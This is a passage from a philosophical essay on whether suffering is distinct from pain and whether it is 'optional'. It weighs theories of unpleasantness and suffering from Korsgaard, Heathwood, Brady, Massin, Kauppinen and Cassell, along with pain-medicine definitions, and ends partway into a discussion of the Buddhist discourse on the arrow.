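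Evaluativism is compatible with a meditator accepting her pain. The pain represents her hand as being in a bad way, and she can notice this, and even feel moved to protect the hand, without wanting the experience to stop. It is less clear whether she can accept an experience that carries the order "less of me!" The order is itself a push against the experience, but she can hear it without being willing to obey. Whether she counts as resisting depends on whether resistance is the order itself or the willingness to obey it.

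### Unpleasantness as a desire that the sensation stop

*Painfulness is not a quale* lists other effects of a typical pain: it seizes the person's attention, she wants it to stop, and she is glad when it does. On the remaining theories, something like this wanting is part of unpleasantness itself rather than an effect of it.

Korsgaard accepts that pain involves sensations of a certain character, but thinks they are painful because "these are sensations that we are inclined to fight". Her evidence is that lying down or taking a tranquilliser helps. Lying down doesn't change the sensations, she says, so it couldn't help if the painfulness lay entirely in them. She thinks grief and rage are painful for a related reason, though in grief we fight the world instead of a sensation. She therefore agrees with Stoics and Buddhists that people could end pain by ceasing to fight, but she doesn't think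 they should. She thinks pain is the perception of a reason to change something, and that many pains are worth having.

If Korsgaard is right, "pain is inevitable, suffering is optional" is true only in the weaker sense that the sensation will come but need not feel bad. On her view, once a person stops fighting the sensation, nothing unpleasant is left to accept.

Rachels doubts Korsgaard's evidence. He suggests that when relaxing soothes a pain, the quality of the pain changes, and most people who have lain down with a headache would probably agree. He also describes a priest who fights his sexual pleasures because he thinks them sinful, even though he finds them pleasant. To handle this case, Korsgaard's theory has to count only the inclination that the experience itself produces.

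Even then, the strength of the inclination often doesn't match the unpleasantness. People struggle hard when tickled, though being tickled may be barely unpleasant. Severe embarrassment can make a person freeze, and some depressed people feel terrible but have almost no impulse to change their condition. One can reply that something is masking the impulse, as when a pinned wrestler can't scratch an itch. That is plausible for the wrestler, who would scratch as soon as he got free, but less so for depression. If the usual description of depression is accurate, people with no training in meditation sometimes feel very bad without resisting it.

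Heathwood's theory copes better with depression because it requires no impulse to act. By a desire he means only favouring something, or giving it a mental "thumbs up", and a depressed person can be against how she feels without trying to change it. His definition is as follows:

A sensation is unpleasant at a given moment if and only if the person having it wants, at that moment, for that particular sensation not to be occurring, and wants this for its own sake.

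"Intrinsically" means for its own sake. A person who cleans a wound with alcohol may welcome the sting as a sign that the alcohol is working, but they don't desire the sting itself. "De re" means that the desire is about this very sensation, not about sensations of a certain kind. Heathwood imagines longing for the taste of Froot Loops, a sugary cereal he loved as a child, and finding it horribly sweet. He wanted a taste of that kind, but did not want the actual taste once he had it. The desire must also exist at the same time as the sensation, so dreading an experience beforehand does not make it unpleasant.

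This gives a neat answer to the heterogeneity problem. Nausea and toothache need have nothing in common except that the person feeling them wants not to be having them. It also explains why pleasantness and unpleasantness are opposites, since wanting to have an experience is the opposite of wanting not to have it.

Rachels argues against desire theories with the case of a blindfolded person who expects a hot poker on her back and is touched with ice instead. She cries out and hates the experience until she feels the ice melt. Rachels thinks the person's dislike is much greater than the unpleasantness of the experience. But a desire theorist can reply that the experience was very unpleasant for a moment, even though its cause was harmless, and nothing in the story rules this out.

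A meditator could meet Heathwood's definition with very little resistance. She may have stopped bracing and trying to get away, but still slightly prefer that the burning not be there. If she had no preference against it, the burning would not be unpleasant by his definition.

### The Euthyphro argument

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Critics of desire theories ask a similar question. Do we want a sensation to stop because it is unpleasant, or is it unpleasant because we want it to stop? The argument goes like this:

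1. People in pain want the sensation to stop because it is unpleasant.
2. According to a desire theory, for the sensation to be unpleasant is just for them to want it to stop.
3. So they want it to stop because they want it to stop.
4. That explains nothing, so if the first step is true, the desire theory is false.

Heathwood replies that the first step is ambiguous. Someone who says he wants a beer because he will find the taste pleasant is talking about the future. He wants it now because he expects to want the taste when he gets it, which isn't circular. Likewise, a patient can dread the dentist's drill because she knows she will want the sensation to stop. Heathwood concedes that this doesn't help with a sensation someone is having now. In that case he denies the first step and says the sensation is unpleasant only because the person wants it gone.

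He accepts this implication. He finds it believable that a peach would not have tasted pleasant to someone who didn't want to be tasting it, but not that God's approval could make an atrocity right. This is fair for a mild case like the peach, but it is harder to believe that the sensation of a kidney stone would be perfectly all right if the patient didn't mind it.

Heathwood's definition treats the sensation as what is unpleasant. Brady (2018), in *Painfulness, Desire, and the Euthyphro Dilemma*, tries to avoid the problem by calling the whole experience unpleasant instead, meaning the sensation together with the desire that the sensation not be occurring. On his view, neither part is unpleasant by itself.

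This removes the circle because the argument now involves two desires with different objects. A person in pain wants the burning to stop, and on the desire theory, that desire helps to make up the unpleasant experience. She may also want the whole experience to stop because it is unpleasant, as we would naturally say. The third step then becomes the claim that she wants the experience to stop because it contains a sensation she wants to be rid of, which is at least a real explanation.

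But Brady still has to explain why she wants the burning to stop, and he can't appeal to its unpleasantness. The most likely explanation is biological. Hall (1989), who also treats the unpleasantness of pain as a separate state of dislike, suggests that learning or evolution has attached this dislike to pain sensations. Animals that didn't mind the sensations of injury would presumably have left fewer descendants. This explains where the desire comes from, but it doesn't give the person a reason for having it. To someone with her hand in ice water, the burning itself seems to be a reason to want it to stop.

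Bain poses a dilemma for the desire theory. If the desire of a person in pain is a mere urge, like an urge to switch on radios, it doesn't make sense of her behaviour or show why her condition is bad. If the desire is an impression that the pain is bad, then the pain is bad because it seems bad to her, and her impression could never be mistaken. Bain thinks an impression that can't be mistaken is not really an impression of anything. A desire theorist might accept that people can't be wrong about whether their own pain is bad, which many would find less strange than Bain does.

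It also matters why an unsatisfied desire is bad for the person who has it. In *Why Take Painkillers?*, Bain describes someone who wants their sick mother to be well. Perhaps the illness itself is bad for this person. Or perhaps the combination of the illness and the wish is bad, in which case losing the wish would help as much as a cure. Most people would be appalled by that suggestion about a sick mother, but it sounds much more sensible about a pain, and it is roughly what people mean when they recommend acceptance. If the combination is what's bad, a desire theory implies that there is as much reason to get rid of the desire as to get rid of the sensation.

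Brady's reply makes the desire theory coherent, but theories on which an experience is already bad before anyone wants it to stop still have an advantage. They fit what people in pain ordinarily say, and the heterogeneity problem, the main reason for preferring the desire theory, is less serious than it looked.

### Where neutral lies

One would expect some experiences to be neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Heathwood's definitions allow for this, since people have no desire either way about many sensations, such as the pressure of a chair. Rachels, however, says every experience is one or the other. Scott Alexander presents a stranger possibility, which he credits to a writer called lsusr, in his November 2025 blog post *In What Sense Is Life Suffering?*

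In lsusr's account of Buddhism, valence works like temperature. Hot and cold are both amounts of heat, even though they seem like opposites with room temperature in between. An Alaskan night at fifty below zero Fahrenheit is still 228 kelvin, and room temperature is special only to creatures like us. On this account, joy and suffering are likewise just smaller and larger amounts of suffering. As a person's suffering decreases, she passes through a state she calls neutral and then becomes happier and happier. Nirvana corresponds to absolute zero, and even the best ordinary pleasures still involve some suffering. "Life is suffering" would then be true in the same sense that every temperature is an amount of heat.

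Alexander finds this helpful for understanding what Buddhists are claiming, whether or not it is true. It addresses the complaint that nirvana sounds like an endless grey okayness. He also thinks it fits what people notice in meditation. Neuroscientists say the brain tries to minimise prediction error, which makes it puzzling that sitting in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens, isn't blissful. A possible answer is that most people can't calm their minds enough, and that trained meditators, who can, do find it blissful. Alexander then turns to the symmetry theory of valence, on which the unpleasantness of a mental state tracks a kind of irregularity or asymmetry in brain activity. Happiness would be brain activity that is more regular than usual, though still less regular than it could be.

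One reader objected that feelings differ from temperature. Something can feel cold and still contain heat, but a feeling that seems good to the person who has it can't secretly be bad. A second reader suggested that pleasures contain bad elements, which people feel but usually overlook. Someone else asked what the Buddhist claim could mean, given that joy and suffering are only subjective. Alexander took the claim to mean that people who attended closely enough would find a single thing at different levels, and suggested that this could be the simplicity or symmetry of their mental states.

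The second reader's suggestion is believable. People sometimes notice a tension in their shoulders only when it goes, and then realise that it had been bothering them all afternoon. But this shows only that many pleasant experiences are mixed, which is a much weaker claim than the temperature model's. Being worse than nirvana doesn't make a pleasure a form of suffering, just as having less money than a billionaire doesn't make someone poor. To show that the true zero is at the top of the scale, one would need a measure of suffering that didn't depend on how experiences seem. Symmetry in the brain is a possible measure, but researchers could only learn that it measures suffering by comparing it with people's reports, and people report that some experiences are good.

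Neuroscience doesn't favour a single quantity either. According to Carruthers, largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence. People can weigh one against the other, but he denies that the two form a single scale around a midpoint. This makes it harder to defend the temperature model, on which pleasure is only a shortage of something else. It also makes Moen's single dimension harder to defend if the brain has to represent valence the way it feels.

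### Which theories allow unpleasantness without resistance

The attitude view requires at least one of these theories to allow for unpleasant experiences that the person does not resist. Most of them do, if "resistance" means struggling against the experience or minding it. But if even a slight preference against a sensation counts as resistance, the desire theories rule out such experiences.

| Theory | What makes an experience unpleasant | Can it be unpleasant without resistance? |
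|---|---|---|
| Felt quality (Rachels) | How it feels | Yes |
| Evaluation (Bain, Carruthers) | It represents something as bad | Yes |
| Command (Barlassina and Hayward) | It includes the command "less of me!" | Only if ignoring the command counts as not resisting |
| Inclination to fight (Korsgaard) | The person is inclined to fight the sensation | No |
| Desire about the sensation (Heathwood) | The person wants the sensation not to be occurring | Without a struggle, yes; without that desire, no |
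| Sensation plus desire (Brady) | It combines a sensation with a desire that the sensation not be occurring | Without minding the whole experience, yes; without that desire, no |

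## Suffering as more than unpleasantness

An itch that lasts two seconds is unpleasant, but few people would call it suffering. Suffering therefore seems to require more than an experience that feels bad. Perhaps the feeling only has to be worse or last longer. Many philosophers and doctors think suffering requires something different in kind, such as an attitude towards the experience or a threat to the person who has it.

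### Whether a threshold is enough

A defender of the valence view can explain why an itch isn't suffering by saying that unpleasant experience must reach some minimum to count. Many ordinary words work this way. One warm afternoon is not a heatwave, although a heatwave consists only of heat. *Defining suffering in pain* (Noe-Steinmüller, Scherbakov and colleagues, 2024) collects definitions of suffering from medicine, psychology and philosophy, and a few of them set a minimum. Aguilera, writing in bioethics, counts an overall state of "significant net negative valence" as suffering. Edwards requires distress that lasts a significant time and is fairly central to the person's mental life.

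Suffering doesn't have to be intensely unpleasant. Boredom never is, yet it can amount to suffering. Kauppinen gives the example of someone with fluid in the middle ear, who hears everything as if underwater. Nothing hurts, but conversations are hard to follow and music is unlistenable, and if this goes on long enough she may well be suffering. But duration alone doesn't turn unpleasantness into suffering, since a scratchy shirt label can be slightly unpleasant all day without making the wearer suffer.

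The valence view can combine the two and also count everything else that feels bad. The person with muffled hearing probably feels left out, frustrated and worried as well, and all of that together may be very unpleasant even if the sound itself is not. Nobody can say exactly how unpleasant an experience must be to count as suffering, just as nobody can say exactly when hot weather becomes a heatwave.

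Brady has a different objection to Mayerfeld's definition of suffering as feeling bad overall. He asks what makes the overall feeling disagreeable. If it is the feeling's intensity, the definition leaves out weak but genuine suffering, and if it is an attitude towards the feeling, Mayerfeld holds an attitude view after all. But someone who thinks that unpleasantness is a felt quality, or that it represents something as bad, can explain why a weak feeling is disagreeable without mentioning an attitude.

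The itch doesn't give the attitude view much support either. If it is annoying enough to make a person scratch, she scratches because she wants to be rid of it. She seems to mind the itch, so on Brady's view she suffers for two seconds. Massin (2019), in *Suffering Pains*, faces the same difficulty with slight pains. He accepts that nobody can suffer slightly, just as nothing can be mildly sublime, and proposes a wider family of reactions that runs from being bothered to suffering. His proposal also sets a threshold for suffering, but applies it to the attitude instead of the feeling. The attitude view needs better evidence, ideally a case of two people whose experiences feel equally bad although only one suffers.

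### Brady's definition and a toothache

Brady defines suffering as an unpleasant experience together with "an occurrent desire that this unpleasant experience not be occurring". On his theory, an unpleasant experience combines a sensation with a desire to be without that sensation.

Suppose a woman has a bad molar and feels a throbbing in her jaw. She wants the throbbing not to be there, and the throbbing and this desire together make up an unpleasant experience, her toothache. She starts to suffer when she also wants to be rid of the toothache and this second desire has some effect, such as distracting her from her work or making her ring dentists. If she becomes so absorbed in a film that the second desire goes dormant, her suffering stops, even if the toothache is still unpleasant at the edge of her attention.

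On this account, a treatment could help her in several ways. An anaesthetic could remove the throbbing. Another treatment might remove her desire for the throbbing to stop, leaving a throb that isn't unpleasant. Stonestreet, reviewing Brady's 2018 book *Suffering and Virtue*, finds it appealing that the theory allows for both. The woman could also stop minding her toothache while it remained unpleasant. On the stronger reading, "suffering is optional" means that this is possible.

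The definition also explains why the meaning of a pain affects whether someone suffers from it. The woman may ignore the ache for days until a friend mentions abscesses, and then be able to think of nothing else. Brady says that when something seems important, it can activate a dormant desire. Intensity works in a similar way, since people usually mind strong pains. But they can also mind a weak feeling, which is how boredom can be suffering.

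As Kauppinen notes, Brady defines an occurrent desire by its effects on attention, motivation and deliberation, regardless of how it feels. So a person who sits quietly with a toothache, without clenching her jaw or telling herself that she can't bear it, still minds the pain if she keeps planning a trip to the dentist to get rid of it. An accepting meditator must stop fighting the pain, and her desire for the experience to end must also have no effect on her at all, although she might still say, if asked, that she would prefer the pain to stop.

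The film example is weaker evidence for Brady's view than it looks. Many people would say that their toothache hurt less while they were watching, and if so, the valence view explains the relief just as well. The example supports Brady's view only if the toothache felt just as bad while the woman ignored it, and an experience probably can't feel very bad to someone who is hardly aware of it.

Jennifer Corns questions whether minding a bad feeling, in the sense of wanting to be rid of it, is useful. Remorse, for example, moves people to apologise. Corns thinks it does so because it feels bad, and that the desire to be rid of it adds nothing. The desire could even do harm, since people can also end remorse by hardening their hearts. Brady replies that a mild pang after a terrible wrong is not enough. Remorse has to hold a person's attention and overcome her laziness or selfishness, and he thinks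 it does this only when she minds it. Corns has the stronger argument, because Brady is describing strong remorse, and a strong bad feeling could hold someone's attention without her wanting to be rid of it.

### Infants and animals

Corns also objects that Brady's definition is too demanding for infants and animals. Suppose the noise of a lawnmower makes her one-year-old suffer. On Brady's theory, the child must want not to hear the noise, and must also want to be rid of the unpleasant experience, which consists partly of that first desire. Corns doubts that a one-year-old can have desires about her own desires.

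Brady agrees that young children probably can't think about their desires. But he says the child only needs to mind the unpleasant experience, not to be aware of the desire that makes the noise unpleasant. He thinks "even one-year-olds are capable of minding unpleasant noises".

This reply doesn't separate minding a noise from minding the experience of it. A baby who cries at a lawnmower wants the noise to stop, but her crying doesn't show that she also wants her experience of it to stop. Brady has since added that babies evidently want to be warm, and that being warm, in the relevant sense, depends on how they feel. He sees no reason why they could have a desire about that but not about feeling bad. This makes it plausible that babies have some desires about their own feelings. But his definition requires two such desires, and a baby with only one of them would presumably cry in the same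 way. The same problem arises with a dog that licks a sore paw.

Some patients can't show what they want. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and colleagues have suggested that people in a persistent vegetative state may have raw emotional feelings without being able to reflect on them. Brady thinks we can doubt that such patients suffer, but he also suggests that their apparent attacks of anger might be a sign of the desires he thinks suffering requires.

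The valence view is simpler to apply to babies and animals. On this view, a baby or a dog suffers if it feels bad enough, and nobody has to find out whether it also has a desire about the feeling. This matters for how people ought to treat animals. The simplicity of the valence view doesn't refute Brady, who can say that animals have the required desires even if we can't detect them separately. But a definition that makes a crying baby's suffering depend on something so hard to detect needs strong support from other cases.

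### Suffering as a reaction to pain

Massin separates pain from suffering more sharply than Brady does. He thinks pain is a state of the body and suffering is an emotion about it. He sets aside questions about the brain because he aims to describe how people ordinarily think and talk about pain and suffering, and he finds four differences between them.

Pain can be in a toe or move up a thigh, whereas suffering has no particular location. Some philosophers deny that pain is literally in the body, because a person with a pain in her finger doesn't get a pain in her mouth by putting the finger there. Massin answers that a person with a tumour in her finger wouldn't get a tumour in her mouth that way either, even though the tumour is literally in her body.

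Suffering is also directed at something, a property philosophers call intentionality. A person can suffer a pain, a loss or an injustice, but the verb "pain" can't be used this way.

Massin also thinks that we can express suffering but not pain. Someone with ringing in the ears can report the ringing and express annoyance at it, but can't express the ringing itself. Likewise, someone in pain can report the pain, but a grimace or an "ouch" expresses suffering. For a similar reason, Massin says that we can have compassion only for suffering. If a friend's foot hurts, we can suffer with him, but we can't share the pain in his foot. Massin traces this idea to Adam Smith, who observed that disappointment in love attracts more sympathy than the greatest bodily evil.

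The differences in location and intentionality are good evidence that "pain" and "suffering" work differently in English. The other two are less convincing. People naturally say that a wince expresses pain, and Massin can deny this only by relying on the division he wants to establish. Compassion doesn't always involve sharing the other person's condition either, since sighted people feel compassion for someone who has gone blind.

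Massin also argues against defining pain as a bodily sensation that someone suffers, a view he attributes to the philosopher Fred Feldman. He gives six arguments, one of which is the Euthyphro argument again. The most effective is that people suffer from hunger, itches and the chills of flu, none of which is a pain. Feldman could reply that only certain sensations become pains when someone suffers them. But then he would have to say which sensations those are, and there would be no reason not to call them pains whether or not anyone suffers them.

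The pain Massin has in mind already feels bad before anyone suffers from it, so his theory implies that an experience can feel bad without the person suffering. He thinks this happens in patients with pain asymbolia. According to most accounts of asymbolia, the patients' pain is not unpleasant, but Massin points out that the patients sometimes said otherwise. One of Schilder and Stengel's patients told them, "Thank you, this was very good, it hurts a lot." In 1937 another patient said that the pain hurt a bit but didn't bother him. Massin concludes that these pains hurt and feel bad, but that the patients don't react to them by suffering.

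If he is right, these people are the examples the attitude view depends on. But "it hurts" may refer only to the sensation, especially when the patient has just called it "very good". A third remark, "it was bad, please something else", does suggest that the pain felt bad, but it also sounds like a request for a change, so this patient may have minded the pain after all. Three short remarks, two of them nearly a century old, are too little evidence to decide the question.

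Massin has another argument that a person can feel that something is good or bad without reacting to it. We can notice that a joke is funny without being amused, and we can still hear the beauty of music we have stopped enjoying. The comparison doesn't help him much, because when a joke fails to amuse us, we are left with something like recognition that it is funny. If pain works the same way, a person who doesn't react may recognise that her pain is bad without feeling bad.

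Massin proposes that suffering is the correct reaction to pain, as fear is to danger and indignation is to injustice. He means that suffering is a fitting reaction, not that people have a moral duty to suffer. It is fitting because pain is bad, and people normally suffer from a pain because they feel that it is bad.

On Massin's view, someone who suffers from her pain has understood it correctly. This reverses the usual thinking behind "suffering is optional", since people who give that advice often suggest that the sufferer is making a mistake, as if she had added something to her pain that didn't belong there. However, Massin also says that nobody is required to suffer. He thinks having no emotional reaction to pain is permissible too, though enjoying it would be incorrect.

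Someone could therefore accept Massin's theory and still take up meditation, because a correct reaction can be worth giving up. Indignation about an old injustice, for example, may be fitting and still spoil every evening. However, his theory makes it harder to justify telling people in pain that their suffering is their own error.

Massin thinks a pain must be somewhere in the body, so his view has the odd consequence that a woman who feels agony in an amputated leg has no pain. He says she hallucinates a pain but really suffers from it, as someone might be frightened by a tarantula that isn't there. This is consistent with the theory, but most people would rather reject the theory than deny that she is in pain.

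### A change in how the world appears

The theories of Brady and Massin work best for bodily pain. Grief is harder for Brady's theory to explain. Kauppinen describes a mother whose child has died in an accident. She is certainly suffering and wants her child back, but she may not want her grief to end, because it seems to her the right response to her loss. Brady could say that she wants the grief both to stop and to continue, but the only reason to think so is that his theory requires it.

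Brady holds that grief ought to be something we mind. In his reply to Corns, he says that mildly unpleasant feelings are not enough when a loved one dies, and that they must be strong enough, or about something important enough, to make us want them to stop. He is right that mild grief would be inadequate, but it doesn't follow that a grieving mother must want to feel better, and many people in her position would be horrified at the suggestion.

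Kauppinen concludes that the attitude in suffering is usually directed at the world. He thinks that to suffer is to experience one's whole situation as bad. He explains this with an idea from the psychologist J. J. Gibson, who thought that we see things in terms of what we can do with them. A flat surface at knee height, for example, looks like something to sit on. Some things also seem to invite action, as a phone does when a message arrives. When a person suffers, these possibilities change. Havi Carel, a philosopher with a chronic illness that makes her breathless, writes that a bicycle is no longer "an invitation for an afternoon of fresh air and freedom" and that her hiking boots sit in the cupboard, too heavy to use.

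Kauppinen holds that suffering requires a pervasive change in how a person sees the world, not just a bad moment. The change can be pervasive in two ways. In depression, almost everything the person considers looks pointless. In grief or jealousy, her thoughts keep returning to one thing, so that a song on the radio or a creak on the stairs reminds her of it. A severe toothache is like grief in this respect. It is part of her situation, and it takes over her attention until everything else looks like an obstacle or an irritation. An equally painful toothache that didn't change her view of the world in this way would not make her suffer.

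This explains several things that are hard to explain with a threshold, such as why muffled hearing can be worse than a sharp but brief pain, and why a pain that prevents someone from playing the guitar can matter more to a musician than to anyone else. But it may not require a separate theory of suffering. Kauppinen says that being averse to one's situation is itself unpleasant, so suffering adds to the unpleasantness of the original pain. A defender of the valence view can say that a person whose world has shrunk suffers more because she feels worse.

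Kauppinen's theory involves resistance, because it requires a felt wish that things were different. To the objection that a severely depressed person might have no desires left and still suffer, he replies that such a person surely thinks something like "Please God, not this!" If she didn't, he says, she would have resigned herself to her condition and stopped suffering. He sees this as a defence of the Buddhist idea that desire is at the root of suffering. So he would agree with Brady that someone who completely accepted her pain would not suffer, however intense it was.

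The reply to the objection is hard to believe, because people whose depression has left them with no wish to change things often seem to be among those who suffer most. Kauppinen himself suggests alternatively that seeing nothing good in one's situation may be enough for suffering of a sort. If so, a person can suffer without any aversion or resistance.

Kauppinen is more persuasive about another kind of acceptance. Brady objected to theories like his that some people are glad to suffer. A criminal may welcome hard labour as the punishment she deserves, and a devout Catholic may whip himself for the love of Christ. It seems wrong to say that they wish their situation were different. Kauppinen answers that the criminal can hate the labour and still approve of having to do something she hates. This distinction is useful to anyone who recommends acceptance, because many people who say they have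 accepted their pain may mean only that they believe it is deserved or meant to be, and that belief does not remove the aversion to the pain itself.

### Threats to the person

Doctors have mostly followed the American physician Eric Cassell, who proposed in 1982 that suffering is severe distress at events that "threaten the intactness of the person". A woman who loses her hair during treatment may suffer a great deal even though losing it doesn't hurt, because her hair is part of how she sees herself. *Suffering and dying well* explains that, on Cassell's view, a person who feels grief, fear or anger is suffering only if she also understands what is happening as a danger to the core of who she is.

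Fajardo-Chica (2026), in *The dual structure of 'total pain'*, finds the same idea in Cicely Saunders, the founder of the hospice movement. Saunders coined the term "total pain" for the distress of dying patients, one of whom said that the pain had started in her back but that now "all of me is wrong". Fajardo-Chica reads Saunders as saying that suffering can have several sources, such as physical, psychological, social and spiritual ones, but that the person experiences it as affecting her as a whole. Minor problems such as a stiff joint and thinning hair do not together amount to suffering if they don't affect her sense of herself, whereas a single severe pain can be enough.

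Cassell's theory explains why people with similar injuries can suffer so differently, and why a doctor who treats only the pain may not help. On this theory, suffering doesn't require resistance, since a person can see that her life is falling apart without fighting it. But it does require a good deal of self-understanding. A newborn has no idea of her future or of who she is, so by Cassell's definition she can't suffer. The theory doesn't fit every adult either. A man with an infected tooth may be frantic with pain while knowing that he'll be himself again after a visit to the dentist.

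Duffee (2019), in *Pain versus suffering*, criticises Cassell's contrast between suffering and pain. In her reading, Cassell thinks of pain as the mind's interpretation of nociception from harmful stimuli such as heat or sharp objects. Pain scientists have recognised since the late 1970s that pain can occur without nociception or a harmful stimulus. Cassell therefore describes one type of pain and overlooks others, such as pain from damaged nerves. His "pain" may also include some of what he calls suffering. His examples of pain without suffering, or suffering without pain, may just show different types of pain. Duffee concludes that Cassell has not yet shown any difference between pain and suffering.

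This criticism is a serious problem for Cassell's argument, but a less serious one for the distinction between pain and suffering. The woman who loses her hair is not in any type of pain that scientists recognise, but she is suffering if her distress is severe. The criticism is stronger for chronic pain, in which fear, loss and hurting are so mixed together that a doctor can't easily tell the pain from the suffering.

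Bueno-Gómez (2017), in *Conceptualizing suffering and pain*, also rejects Cassell's picture of people as "intact beings". She defines suffering as an unpleasant or even anguishing experience that severely affects a person's body and mind and her existence as a whole. This definition keeps Cassell's plausible claim that suffering affects people deeply, without requiring the sufferer to believe she is under threat.

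### Disruption, and whether suffering must be felt

Some philosophers think that suffering is a kind of disruption. Tom McClelland locates the disruption in a person's mind, whereas Corns locates it in agency. In her view, a person acts as a living body, a thinker and a member of society, and also in narrower roles, such as a mother, a university employee or a fan of Celtic football club. She thinks a significant disruption of any one of these is enough for suffering.

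Brady replies with counterexamples. People who have just fallen in love can't think straight, lose their appetite and neglect their friends, but they are blissfully happy. Heroin also disrupts agency, but the pleasure it gives isn't suffering. An idler whose parents have secretly decided to stop his allowance isn't suffering yet. Brady also describes someone who cries himself to sleep every night after a break-up, then gets up, goes for a run, works productively and enjoys seeing his friends. He suffers at night, although his agency is more or less intact.

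Brady added a more general argument in 2025. It is aimed at every theory on which suffering is something objective that need not be felt:

1. On any such theory, suffering undermines some good feature of a life, such as agency or flourishing.
2. So if something promotes that feature, the theory implies that it is not suffering.
3. Pain that works properly and fitting remorse promote any feature of this kind that is worth mentioning.
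4. But pain and remorse of this sort are real suffering.
5. So the objective theories are false.

To support the third step, Brady says that pain protects the body better than seeing an injury or believing that one is injured. The surgeon Paul Brand tried to build a warning system for people who could not feel pain, but painless signals did not work. Remorse similarly makes people apologise more reliably than just thinking they have done wrong.

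Corns can answer that the same experience may disrupt one part of a person's agency and help her overall. Hunger may be good for someone who is dangerously overweight while still disrupting her as a living body. Brady replies that what is good for her is eating less, and that if a pill could take away the hunger, she should take it. This reply creates a problem for his own argument, because the same test seems to apply to pain. If a painless alarm could protect our bodies just as well, most of us would choose it. Brady would say that pain is still valuable as a fitting response to injury, but this kind of claim is believable for remorse and much less so for the pain of a burnt hand.

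The fourth step can also be challenged. Tyler Tate, who defends an objective theory, denies that the pains a child needs to grow up well are suffering. Brady's best reply is that grief is clearly suffering and can still be part of a good life.

The counterexamples are more convincing than the general argument, and together with grief they make a good case that suffering has to be felt. But they don't favour Brady's own definition over the valence view. He says that pain, nausea, shame, loneliness and boredom are alike in being extremely unpleasant. He also says that the person who cries at night is suffering because his regret and sadness "feel awful", and Mayerfeld could say exactly the same.

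### Definitions in pain medicine

The review by Noe-Steinmüller and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to find out what pain researchers mean by suffering. They started with more than 6,000 search results and kept 111 articles that discussed the idea of suffering in connection with physical pain, 60 of which defined it explicitly. They then built their own definition from elements that appeared in at least two of those 60 definitions. It defines suffering as a response to a perceived threat to someone's self and identity as a person, and Cohen and colleagues later adopted it.

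They also sorted suffering into eight dimensions: social, physical, personal, spiritual, existential, cultural, cognitive and affective. The existential dimension, which includes the feeling of having lost one's future, came up in 37 articles, the social in 36 and the spiritual in only seven. Unlike Cassell, the team say that newborns can suffer, because a newborn faces a threat as a self, though not yet as a person.

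None of the definitions of suffering in *Defining suffering in pain* equates it with resistance to pain. One mentions a struggle to feel at home in the world, but another comes close to the opposite of the popular saying, because it describes a person who feels under constant threat and has used up the physical and social resources "that might have made resistance possible".

The review is good evidence of how researchers use the word "suffering", but weaker evidence of what suffering is. Many of the articles build on Cassell, so the prominence of a threat to the person is unsurprising. The team checked their definition against ones that two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-3, wrote from the same literature. These scored 0.965 and 0.941 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. But Cassell's definition scored 0.913 against one that simply calls suffering an unpleasant experience with a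 negative response to a stimulus. A measure that rates those two as so similar is of little use for judging whether a definition is right.

Researchers don't agree on how to measure suffering either. One team added up ratings of depression, anxiety, frustration, fear and anger, while another asked patients directly how much they were suffering. These methods could easily produce different results for the same patient, since how angry someone is about her pain may not match how much she is suffering.

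The team hold that pain and suffering are distinct but can each cause or worsen the other. In a January 2026 essay in the journal *Pain*, Mark Sullivan and Amanda Williams agree that each can cause the other but question the boundary between them. Sullivan summarises their case in *Debating About the Boundary Between Pain and Suffering*, a column on the website QOSHE. Doctors usually assume that an injury causes pain and the pain causes suffering, so they try to relieve the suffering by reducing the pain. Sullivan and Williams, who have treated chronic pain for decades, think that suffering often causes pain as well. They point to conditions such as fibromyalgia, which make people hurt all over although doctors may find no damage, and which seem strongly linked to psychological trauma. Some newer therapies try to relieve pain by addressing the patient's sense of danger or past trauma.

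Sullivan also borrows an example from the pain scientist Patrick Wall. Hitting your own thumb with a hammer feels different from having someone else hit it, even if the blow is the same, partly because of what the blow means to you.

Sullivan concludes from this that we should keep the distinction but regard pain as a type of suffering. The evidence that pain and suffering cause each other doesn't establish this, since poverty and illness also cause each other and neither is a type of the other. Sullivan would need to show that everyone in pain is suffering, including someone who has just pricked a finger. A valence view without a threshold would imply this, but Sullivan's argument about causes does not.

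The saying "pain is inevitable, suffering is optional" would contradict itself if pain were a kind of suffering, because some suffering would then be inevitable. Sullivan compares his proposal with the first of the Buddha's Four Noble Truths, which he reads as counting physical pain as dukkha (suffering). On that reading, a saying that some people think of as Buddhist conflicts with the first Truth.

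## What the Buddhist texts say about pain, dukkha and craving

People who credit "pain is inevitable, suffering is optional" to the Buddha rely mainly on one discourse in the Pali Canon, the scriptures of Theravāda Buddhism. The canon distinguishes bodily pain from a mental pain that awakened people no longer feel. But the Pali word *dukkha*, usually translated as "suffering", covers both, and several other discourses are hard to reconcile with the saying.

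### The discourse on the arrow

In the *Sallatha Sutta*, the discourse on the arrow, the Buddha tells his monks that untrained people and well-trained disciples alike have pleasant, painful and neutral feelings. When untrained people have a painful feeling, they grieve, wail, beat their breasts and become distraught. So they have two feelings, one bodily and one mental, as if someone had shot them with an arrow and then at once with another. Trained disciples don't grieve or wail, and they have only the bodily feeling, as if someone had shot them only once. According to a note in Bhikkhu Bodhi's translation, in Dhamma.gift's *Saṁyutta Nikāya*, the ancient commentators imagined the second wound an inch or two from the first and thought the second would hurt more.

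"Feeling" here translates *vedanā*, the pleasant, painful or neutral tone of an experience, which is close to what philosophers call valence. The arrow that strikes everyone is a painful feeling (*dukkhā vedanā*), so it seems to be more than a bare sensation of burning or pressure. If so, the trained disciple's pain still feels bad, like the accepting meditator's and unlike the indifferent patient's. A defender of the valence view would say that a disciple in severe pain is suffering.

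A verse at the end of the discourse seems to go further. Read literally, it means that a wise person has no feelings, pleasant or painful. Bodhi adds the word "mental", so the wise person lacks only mental feelings. In Bhikkhu Sujato's translation, in Reading Faithfully's *Saṁyutta Nikāya 36.6*, the wise person is not "affected by feelings of pleasure and pain". Both translators sensibly avoid a contradiction, because the disciple does feel pain earlier in the discourse.

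The commentators thought the Buddha was talking mainly about the arahant, a fully awakened person, though they allowed that his words also fit the non-returner, who is one stage short of full awakening. They added that everyone with a body feels bodily pain, including Buddhas. Because the person who escapes the second arrow is at or near the end of the Buddhist path, the discourse supports the saying as everyday advice less than people suppose.

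### Whether the second arrow is resistance

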